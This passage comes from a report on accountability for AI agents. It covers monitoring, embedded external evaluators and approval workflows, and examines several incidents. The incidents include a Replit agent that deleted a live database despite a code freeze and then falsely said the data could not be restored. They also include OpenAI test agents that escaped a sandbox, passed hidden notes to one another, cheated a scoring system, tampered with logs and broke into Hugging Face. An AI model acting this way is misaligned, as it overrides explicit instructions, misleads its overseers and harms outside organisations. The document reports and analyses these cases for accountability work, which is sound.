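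Chan and colleagues identify two groups of companies that could still exert some control. Cloud companies could notice very large deployments from the computing power they use, and ask the customer to prove that monitoring is in place. Providers of tools and services could refuse agents without an identifier. A bank, for example, might accept only agents from operators it trusts.

Both would be easy to avoid on a small scale. An agent running on a home computer uses no cloud service, and it can operate a website through the ordinary pages that people use. Chan and colleagues reply that many users will still prefer the interfaces built for agents because they are more convenient. That is a good reason to expect honest users to comply, but a fraudster would put up with some inconvenience. For high-risk actions, they suggest requiring proof that a person is involved, though agents might forge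 or steal the documents used as proof. If an agent's owner won't cooperate, the best protection may be the check that a bank or laboratory supplier applies to every customer, human or software.

### Agents that deal with other companies' agents

Suppose the reporting agent gets its prices by asking a supplier's agent instead of reading a web page. The reply includes a sentence asking for a copy of the report, and the reporting agent sends one. The company's trace contains the sentence, but the explanation for it is in the supplier's trace. Someone at the supplier may have written it deliberately, or an attacker may have planted it in a document that the supplier's agent read.

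Neither company will want to give the other its full records. Instead, both agents could attach the same identifier to the exchange, and each company could keep its own trace and give the other a hash of the relevant entries. If a dispute followed, an independent investigator could verify and compare both traces. The companies would have to agree to this in advance. It would not help with a stranger's agent, or with a malicious tool server that imitates a trusted one, which Gaire and colleagues list among the known attacks.

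### Surveillance and concentrated power

Chan and colleagues raise an objection to their own proposals: a more complete view of what agents do is also more useful to someone who wants to spy on people. If agents handle people's shopping, correspondence and legal affairs, a record of the agents' actions is close to a record of those people's lives. It may also be easier to collect than records of human activity, because so much agent activity passes through a few companies. A handful of firms dominate cloud computing, and Chan and colleagues say that watching all their customers would amount to watching much of society.

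If banks and shops accepted only agents from certified operators, people would have to use those operators even if they kept excessive logs or didn't support the user's language. With few operators left, a fault at one would also affect far more people.

Chan and colleagues suggest several remedies:

- Collect less where the risk is low. The US regulator of futures markets, for example, collects identifying details for traders above a certain size.
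- Restrict access to what has been collected. A researcher might get only statistics, while an investigator with good reason could ask for one named user's records.
- Let users, or representatives who answer to them, decide who may use the data.
- Require identifiers only for dangerous tools, such as laboratory services that handle pathogens, and concentrate on businesses over private individuals.
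- Begin with voluntary standards and free software for issuing identifiers, so that people can comply without joining a large operator. The model is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free security certificates.
- Take compliance into account when deciding liability, instead of shutting out agents that don't comply.

These remedies answer a good part of the objection, but they have weaknesses. Voluntary standards miss malicious users, as Chan and colleagues accept, and those users are among the main reasons for wanting visibility. A limit on access protects people only while whoever holds the data respects it, whereas not collecting the data removes the risk of a leak.

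How much central collection is necessary depends on the harm. Investigating the leaked report requires only that the company keep the trace and release the relevant run when someone shows a good reason, not a national database of agent activity. Detecting collusion between pricing agents requires data from several companies, but a regulator could start with the prices and ask for traces only if the prices looked suspicious. The case for routine central monitoring is strongest for harms that would be catastrophic and that no company could see on its own, and even then it could cover only a few dangerous services.

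### When the organisation that must explain lacks the records

Keeping records local works only if the organisation that has to answer for a decision has them. EU law is getting better at determining which organisation has the duty to explain, but Jankov and Piernot (2026) argue in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that someone else often has the evidence.

Jankov and Piernot give the example of a lender that turns down an application because of an AI-assisted credit score. The applicant asks the lender for an explanation, but a software supplier may have set the threshold, another company may run the model, and a third may have provided some of the data. Jankov and Piernot say that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, settings or any later processing of the result. The lender could then show that the service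 returned a score of 540, but not how it arrived at that score.

This gets harder over time because suppliers update or replace the models they host. A system that the lender tested in spring may behave differently in autumn, and without a record of versions, the lender may not know which system it should be explaining.

A supplier may also hold the crucial log but owe the applicant nothing, and it may delete the log after 30 days to save money. A court can sometimes order a company to hand over evidence, but only if the evidence still exists. The lender has the best chance of securing these records before it signs the contract, when it can require the supplier to send the model version, threshold and retrieved documents with every score. The lender can then store them itself. A large bank can probably insist on this, but a small business that buys a standard service usually has to accept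 the supplier's terms, which is an argument for making some of these records compulsory.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

The imbalance is greatest between the leading AI laboratories and everyone else, since the laboratories have the best records of how their models behave and decide who may read those records. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model from outside isn't enough. Some of the worst failures could happen while a company is using a model internally, long before release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs, which an outsider can't establish by sending prompts to the finished product.

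In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Instead, evaluators see the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company has no veto over publication.

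The first results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

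Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they still have to take METR's word for what the missing evidence shows. They have some reason to trust METR, because it has published a disagreement with the company it was reviewing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it read a private version of the report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of mid-July were low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

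### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed during its largest training run of this kind. Apollo Research will examine, among other things, whether the company could detect a model's reasoning about subverting its controls. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.

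OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo Research's conclusions, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research may say so. Otherwise, readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI had refused to answer a question or nobody had asked it.

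Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter, six-week arrangement starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. These staff can read models' unedited reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. OpenAI decides on any request for further access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

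In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

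Von Arx's criticism is important because outsiders learn which records to ask for by talking with staff. An assessor with access to every trace in a database won't find an agent whose activity nobody logged, but an engineer might mention that agent informally.

Transluce's agreement may contain the restriction that most limits what the public learns. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. Its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can question OpenAI's executives about a problem with an internal model, but the public would not learn of the problem from Transluce's report.

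## When agents have caused harm, who answered for it?

In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a customer's live database, and within days the head of the company that built the agent called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund. A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, and in December 2026 lawyers and regulators were still arguing over who was to blame. The records were far more extensive in the second case, so their quality doesn't explain the difference.

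### Replit's agent and the deleted database

Replit offers an agent that builds software from descriptions users type in a chat. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was testing it in a 12-day experiment when it deleted his live production database, even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had violated explicit instructions and had "panicked instead of thinking". It rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100 when asked for a score.

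The agent wrote this apparent confession after the event, in reply to Lemkin's questions, so it is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the database. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. LatestLY's *Replit AI goes rogue* reproduces his posts from the time, in which he first repeats this answer and then reports that the restore function worked. According to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), Lemkin thought the agent might have made the answer up or lacked information about its recovery options. If he had relied on the chat alone, he would have given up on recoverable data.

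Lemkin blamed Replit, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted most of the blame. He wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". NDTV reported that he also offered Lemkin a refund and promised a post-mortem to establish what had happened. Lemkin therefore lost mainly time, while Replit lost some revenue and a good deal of credibility. Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, improved its restore function, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

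Masad could order all of these changes without knowing why the model had issued the command. Separate databases and the planning mode put limits in the software, whereas Lemkin's freeze had been only an instruction to the model. Few customers would expect a product's default settings to put their live data at risk, though one could blame Lemkin for letting an experimental agent work so close to it.

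### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can find and exploit security flaws. For these tests, it switches off some safeguards that would hide what the models can do, and runs the agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. In July 2026, agents in these tests escaped the sandbox. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to their tasks, and broke into its production systems between 11 and 13 July.

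According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI describes the attack as an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve their tasks, which would make it a control incident under the NIST guidance.

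Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that the company discovered the intrusion itself, through AI-assisted monitoring. It then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and they reconstructed the timeline within hours. The company first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. From the log, Hugging Face could tell what the attacker had done and that the attacker was a system of AI agents. It couldn't tell who operated them, so it couldn't name a culprit when it reported the break-in to law enforcement.

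*OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI held the agents' traces but apparently didn't know they had attacked an outside company until Hugging Face published its disclosure. OpenAI's staff detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. For about a week after the break-in, then, both companies had records of the attack, but neither knew the other was involved.

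The agent identifiers that Chan and colleagues propose are meant for this situation, but they would probably not have helped much. The agents used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and an agent that uses someone else's identity to get in is unlikely to keep its own identifier attached.

### The warnings before the break-in

OpenAI's report also describes the two months before the attack, when the agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages.

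| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes asking other agents for missing files | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | Around this time, one team observed the notes and some forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Gained administrator rights over the store | |
| 27 June | Continued to share tools and credentials | An alarm went off. Responders traced the activity to a security test, and staff on call advised that the test didn't have to stop |
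| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | A second alarm. Responders took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7–8 July | Built a new message board and reached the internet again | Testing resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 19–21 July | | Detected suspicious activity, informed Hugging Face and told the public |

OpenAI's monitoring worked at least twice before the break-in. On 27 June, OpenAI received an alarm, and people investigated it, correctly identified the source, and then let the test continue. Knight Capital's staff, by contrast, ignored emails that nobody had designed as warnings. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

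It is hard to blame whoever was on call that day, because a security test is supposed to produce attacks, which gave the responders an innocent explanation for what they saw. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise in early July that the agents were communicating, or why this mattered. Others at the company knew, but the information had not reached the people with the authority to act on it, and better logs would not have fixed that.

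OpenAI had also given many agents the same credential for the software store. As with a shared API key, this makes it harder to tell which agent did what. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work.

The company says the safeguards around its released products would have recognised the activity as unsafe, but the models in the test ran without them. There is a good reason to test a model that way, but switching off its own safeguards makes the checks around it more important, and those checks failed.

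### Who could check OpenAI's account

Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reports that OpenAI used AI agents to search more than seven billion logs to reconstruct the incident. The search took three million hours of computing on specialised chips, which experts valued at between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI may have covered this from its existing research budget, so the extra cost could be smaller. By the end of July, OpenAI had found four other services that its agents had accessed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said when asked that there could be more.

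OpenAI published its 37-page report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, published a 91-page report the same day (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Three outside investigators had worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

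They found that about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, had used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat that worked for the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating. Greenblatt's summary (2026), published under the same title, mentions that they sometimes tried to tamper with logs as part of this. The agents thus had their own motive to alter the record, which is a strong reason to store traces where agents can't write to them.

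This investigation supports OpenAI's account of how the agents behaved, but it doesn't confirm its whole report. Redwood Research says the investigators hadn't seen that report before publication and that checking its claims was outside their task. They also changed some of their text, including its emphasis and tone, after feedback from OpenAI. The account of what staff knew on 27 June therefore rests largely on OpenAI's word. It is still fairly credible, because a company has little reason to invent a missed warning.

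The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces so that every researcher could study them. He also told Forlini that reading agents' logs and traces is "101 of agent monitoring". That criticism is fair about the delay before 19 July, although OpenAI's staff had looked into some of the activity in June. Publishing the traces in full would be risky because they contain working attack methods and other people's credentials. Delangue has asked for redacted traces, which would reduce that risk but let OpenAI choose what to remove.

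### Who paid, and who went to court

Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace its credentials and bring in outside specialists. Delangue made two demands, neither through a lawsuit, and the second was that OpenAI commit $100 million.

The first lawsuit came from an organisation that the agents hadn't attacked. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in California on 29 September, arguing that responding to the incident took work and resources away from its other activities. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST mainly wants a court order to prevent similar break-ins. LASST objects to OpenAI's decisions to disable safeguards and to give agents tasks that they couldn't solve as intended. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin,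 2026) reports that OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed with a lawsuit on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of knowingly testing a dangerous product without proper oversight and misleading the public about it. The state wants the court to change OpenAI's practices and impose financial penalties (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*). It alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says that it has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, and that California has singled it out for difficulties that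 other leading AI companies share.

Much of this dispute depends on what people at OpenAI knew. LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the break-in with actual knowledge or by wilfully ignoring the danger. Both sides can cite the alarm of 27 June. LASST can argue that staff knew the agents were misusing internal systems and let them continue, while OpenAI can argue that nobody on call had reason to expect an attack on an outside company. The trace of the agents' actions isn't enough to settle this, because the question is what staff should have concluded from it.

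Even basic descriptions of the model differ. A coalition of state attorneys general has demanded more transparency from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that the company "released" the experimental model in July. OpenAI calls the model that drove the incident an internal prototype that it never intended to release.

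OpenAI's plans include tighter limits on its research network, regular security tests, monitoring of models' written reasoning and a central process for handling incidents. The central process most directly addresses the failure of 27 June. An OpenAI engineer said in August that the company was slowing its research to improve security.

### Anthropic's models and the European Commission

The Hugging Face break-in, a scandal for one of Anthropic's competitors, prompted Anthropic to search its own tests for similar incidents, and it found three. Its models had "gained unauthorised access" to outside organisations during tests that should have kept them away from real systems, as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) quotes the company. Anthropic, whose models had done the damage, announced these incidents itself, whereas Hugging Face had announced its own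 break-in before it knew who was responsible.

Both companies told the European Commission about their incidents before going public, according to officials quoted in Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October, the Commission sent both companies formal requests for information. It asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

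No one could answer these questions from a single trace. The number of incidents a company reports depends on how thoroughly it has searched its logs and on what it counts as an incident. If one company reports three incidents to the Commission and another reports 80, the Commission can't tell from the figures alone whether the first has safer agents or has looked less carefully.

By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg story cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Officially, the Commission had only asked for information and was still assessing the replies. The AI Act's exemption for research activities is one obstacle,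 because both companies' incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the law covers such failures.

### The strike on a school in Minab

In all these cases, an agent took the harmful step without anyone approving it. A strike in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, suggests that requiring a person to approve each decision does not settle who answers for it. The strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. People formally made the decisions, but the US military was using Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

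The causes are disputed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

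The officials' explanations are compatible, since a database could have listed the building wrongly and a reviewer could have trusted the system's output too readily to notice. To find out whether that happened, an investigator would need to know what the system showed the reviewer, how old the information was, how long the reviewer had and what happened to the warnings. Amodei's statement fits the limits on what a model's developer can see. Nobody outside the US government can yet check whether the approval was a real decision or a formality.

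### What the records could settle

Records settled the Replit case almost completely, because the restored database showed that the agent's story was false, and Lemkin and Masad agreed about what should change. The broad facts of the Hugging Face case are also fairly clear, but the parties disagree about what OpenAI owed to outsiders. They need to decide whether a company may run such tests with safeguards off and how sure it must be that the sandbox will hold, and more logs would not answer either question.

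*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) argues that calling a system "autonomous" to explain a failure draws attention away from human decisions about its training, permissions and deployment. The Hugging Face case supports this. People chose to give the agents a shared credential and to let the test continue after the first alarm, and those choices are easy to overlook when the incident is described, naturally enough, as the work of "rogue agents". The paper goes further, claiming that whatever a system seems to decide always carries out objectives and limits that people originally chose. That is true in a sense, but it makes the choice sound more specific than it was, because OpenAI's staff set the conditions in which the agents could attack somebody but none of them chose Hugging Face as the target.

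These incidents are not a representative sample, so they can't show how often agents cause harm or how often someone answers for it. Lemkin had an audience for his posts, and Hugging Face was able to detect the intrusion and willing to announce it. A small firm might not have noticed it. Sudden, dramatic failures are also more likely to make the news than slow ones, such as a slight bias in hiring. And because an incident without a record is hard to report, published cases probably make traces look more useful than they usually are.

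Many more incidents seem to exist. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens across all the major AI companies before the summer's disclosures were complete, and Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible examples. The larger number includes suspected cases and surely many trivial ones, so it is not a count of harms. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious, or at least review the investigations. That would also cover cases like the alarm of 27 June, which at most companies would never become public unless a break-in followed.

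## Can a named person inside an organisation answer for an agent?

When the alarm went off at OpenAI on 27 June, staff investigated it, but the people with the authority to act did not know what others at the company knew about the agents. Accountable management tries to prevent this by deciding in advance who does what. For the reporting agent, the company would name one person as its owner, say the head of sales operations, who could switch the agent off without asking anyone. It would divide the other duties among executives, the team that built the agent, security staff and the managers who use it. Someone would sign a record of what the agent may do and why the company accepts the remaining risk. Employees would know whom to call if something looked wrong, and nobody could change the agent's model, tools or permissions without a review.

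The owner can answer for the leaked email without having approved it, but needs to be able to explain why the agent could send it, what the company had done to prevent a leak, and who was supposed to notice.

### Singapore's framework

IMDA's framework is the fullest official guidance on these arrangements. MDDI, Singapore's ministry for digital development, announced it in January in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA revised the framework in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. It is voluntary, so ignoring it does not in itself break the law.

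IMDA's framework has four parts: assess and limit the risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls throughout the agent's life, and help users act responsibly. IMDA holds both the company and the people who oversee its agents accountable, but it doesn't explain how they should share the blame after a failure, when their interests may conflict.

IMDA does suggest how to divide the work. The right-hand column applies its example to the reporting agent.

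| Group | Duties in IMDA's example | Possible duty for the reporting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Executives and department heads | Set goals, permitted uses, limits on data and escalation processes | Decide whether one agent may both read deal files and write to outsiders |
| Product team | Design, test and monitor the agent, and teach people to use it | Notice in testing that the agent emails reports to addresses it has found itself |
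| Security team | Set minimum safeguards and attack the system to find weaknesses | Plant an instruction in a web page and see whether the agent follows it |
| Users | Follow the rules, attend training and report problems promptly | Specify who should receive the report |

None of these groups has the explicit authority to stop the agent. Elsewhere IMDA recommends that organisations have procedures for taking agents offline, and that they tie each agent's identity to a user, a department or a supervising agent. But if the company ties the reporting agent to "the sales division", it still doesn't know which person will respond to a call at night.

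PwC Singapore divides duties more specifically for the three agents it uses to draft research sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the business needs the system and remains accountable for its responsible use, including human oversight. The technology risk team advises on controls and access rights. The AI Factory, an internal group, builds and monitors the system and manages changes to the model so users don't have to. Subject specialists check each draft for accuracy and completeness before anyone relies on it.

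This arrangement sensibly separates the person who answers for the system from the people who check its output. It is also a fairly easy case, because the agents produce drafts, and a specialist who finds a mistake can correct it before it has any effect. The reporting agent's email takes effect at once, so its owner would depend much more on the limits that other teams had set.

The owner also depends on suppliers. IMDA recommends settling security, performance and data protection in the contract, and asking suppliers for features such as a separate identity for each agent and logs of its tool calls. If a supplier refuses, the company can choose another, build its own agent or keep sensitive data away from the supplier's agent. An owner who can do none of these has accepted a risk they can't control.

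### Keeping the sign-off up to date

An agent can change after its owner has signed it off. BCG's *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission* (2025) warns that a company may give a successful agent more autonomy or new capabilities without a full review, which could have dramatic effects. It cites a survey in which 10% of organisations had handed decision-making powers to AI and expected the figure to reach 35% in three years.

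IMDA recommends defining in advance which events trigger a review, such as a new model or tool, a change in the business, worse performance or new regulation. A small edit to a prompt might need only a light check, while a new model or greater autonomy might need a full review. A change that affects high-stakes decisions might require the company to reassess the risks immediately.

The owner should review any change to what the agent can read or whom it can contact, however small. Giving the reporting agent access to the folder that contains the deal file might take one line in a settings file, but it creates the combination that caused the leak.

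### Deciding which actions need approval

Many companies also want a person to approve certain actions before they happen. IMDA suggests four kinds:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data
- irreversible actions, such as making payments or sending messages
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work
- anything above a limit the user has set, such as purchases over a certain amount.

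Dayos, a company that automates business software, used similar criteria when it replaced its own IT help desk system with an agent. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then sorted the requests into three tiers.

The first tier, 60% of requests, includes password resets and access requests. The agent proposes a solution and the employee who asked for help confirms it, with no engineer involved. A reviewer audits a selection of these cases "biweekly", which presumably means every two weeks. The second tier, 30%, includes failed connections between systems. The agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it first. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes and the release of new software.

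Password resets cast doubt on Dayos's argument that mistakes in the first tier do no lasting damage because every action is reversible. If an impostor asks for a reset, the impostor is also the person who confirms the agent's proposal. The company can change the password again, but the impostor will still know whatever they read in the meantime.

Audits also have trouble finding rare mistakes. Suppose an agent completes 6,000 such actions a day and gets one in a thousand wrong. In two weeks it makes 84 mistakes in 84,000 actions. A reviewer who reads 200 of those actions, chosen at random, has about an 18% chance of seeing a mistake. Audits like this are good for finding common faults, but a company needs some other protection against rare and serious ones.

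Tencent sets approval levels for its coding agent, CodeBuddy, by type of action. By default, CodeBuddy can read files without asking. It needs approval to edit a file, and that approval expires at the end of the session. It also needs approval to run a command or contact a website, and approval for a command is permanent for that command or project. Separate rules determine whether tools connected through the Model Context Protocol are allowed, denied or need approval. Users and organisations can loosen or tighten the defaults for each project.

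A permanent approval is risky because a later command may resemble the approved one but do something else. In Tencent's example, a developer has approved a command that fetches documentation from a website. A later command fetches the same page but also writes an unexpected file. CodeBuddy can flag this as suspicious and prompt for approval again.

CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language. In Tencent's example, it explains that a long database command will make a compressed backup and leave the original unchanged. A user can judge this explanation much more easily than the command itself. However, the explanation reads as if the agent wrote it. If the same model writes the command and the explanation, one misunderstanding could make both wrong.

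With these defaults, the reporting agent would have opened the deal file without asking. It might first have asked for approval when it was about to send the email. A reviewer could easily approve a request that said only "Send the quarterly report?", but would have a reason to check if it said "Send the quarterly report to an outside address that isn't in our contacts? This run opened a restricted file." IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear. The software can include the warning about the file only if it already keeps track of the agent's earlier steps.

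### Twenty-five hours of review a day

IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent once there are many of them. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and 5% need approval. Reviewing those 500 requests at three minutes each would take 25 hours a day, which is more than three people could do in eight-hour shifts, even if they did nothing else and never took a break.

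One person can properly review 160 of the 500 daily requests in eight hours. The other 340 wait, and after five days the backlog is 1,700. To clear all 500 each day, the reviewer would have to spend less than a minute on each, and a manager waiting for a report will press the reviewer to work that fast. If the company instead sent 30% of actions to a reviewer, the share of requests that need an engineer's approval at Dayos, the work would take 150 hours a day.

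The company can reduce the number of requests with better limits and automatic checks, but automation bias remains. This is people's tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has worked well. If one request in 100 is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time and may go a whole morning without seeing a harmful request. A more reliable agent makes this problem worse because harmful requests are even rarer.

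The people who approved commands by hand in Anthropic's study missed most of the dangerous ones. They may have had less at stake than an employee who protects the company's own systems, so a well-run security team might do better. But they only had to judge their own session, whereas a reviewer with 500 requests a day has to keep switching between other people's tasks.

In some workplaces, people also have a social reason to approve. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed a recruiting director whose team usually follows its AI system's recommendation. Anyone who disagrees has to tell the team why, and the director said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". A reviewer in that position might notice a problem and still approve.

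### Can a company tell whether its reviewers are reviewing?

IMDA recommends auditing the reviewers as well as the agents, and in May it added two measures. One is the override rate, the share of an agent's proposed actions that people reject or change. A low rate may indicate rubber-stamping. The other is response time, because a very quick answer may mean the reviewer is tired or trusts the agent too much.

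The override rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent is wrong. Suppose 10 of the day's 500 requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer rejects those 10, for an override rate of 2%. A careless reviewer who rejects 10 requests at random has the same rate but catches, on average, one harmful request every five days. If the agent improves until only two requests a day are harmful, the perfect reviewer's rate falls to 0.4%, which looks like rubber-stamping.

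A high override rate can also mislead. A restaurant worker told Lee and colleagues that staff follow the scheduling system for a while after a manager checks on them, then go back to what they prefer. Their override rate would be high because they don't like the system, not because they have checked its schedule for mistakes.

Response time is more useful for finding reviews that can't have been real. If someone approved the reporting agent's email four seconds after receiving it, they didn't read its 18-page attachment. But a slow answer may only mean that the reviewer was away from their desk, and staff who know the company measures their speed can wait before they click. A quick answer isn't always bad either. The experts in Lee and colleagues' study wanted brief signals they could compare quickly with their own judgement.

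IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from everyone else's. This could identify someone who approves everything, but it could equally identify the only reviewer who reads the requests, so the company should examine the decisions themselves before retraining anyone.

A company can test a reviewer more directly by planting harmful requests among the real ones, with the action disabled, and counting how many the reviewer stops. This also gives the reviewer a reason to pay attention. But if a reviewer stops 14 of 20 planted requests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%, so the company needs many tests. The planted requests also have to resemble the real danger, because a reviewer who has learned to spot obvious fakes might still approve the reporting agent's email.

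### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how a person can take the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside during a collision, but here blaming the person protects the reputation of the system and of the organisation behind it.

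An approval step can easily create such a zone. Suppose the company responds to the leak by making a junior analyst approve every email the agent sends outside the company. The analyst gets 500 requests a day, has under a minute for each, and can't see which files the agent has opened. Six months later, another confidential report goes out. The trace shows that the analyst approved the email and when, but it doesn't name the executives who gave the agent both permissions or the manager who decided that one reviewer was enough. This makes the analyst the easiest person to identify, whether or not they deserve any blame.

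Lee and colleagues give the best picture of what this is like for workers. They interviewed 16 people in the United States (six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management), each for about an hour and a half at their workplace. All had used an AI system regularly for at least three months. For each system, they asked who made the decision that mattered, who could change it, who had to explain it and who suffered if it went wrong. They found three roles.

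As an assistant, the AI gave advice and the worker decided. A radiologist, for example, could check the software's findings against the scan and overrule them. As a manager, the AI assigned work or made a recommendation that people were expected to follow. As an arbiter, the AI made the decision and the worker had to explain it to somebody else.

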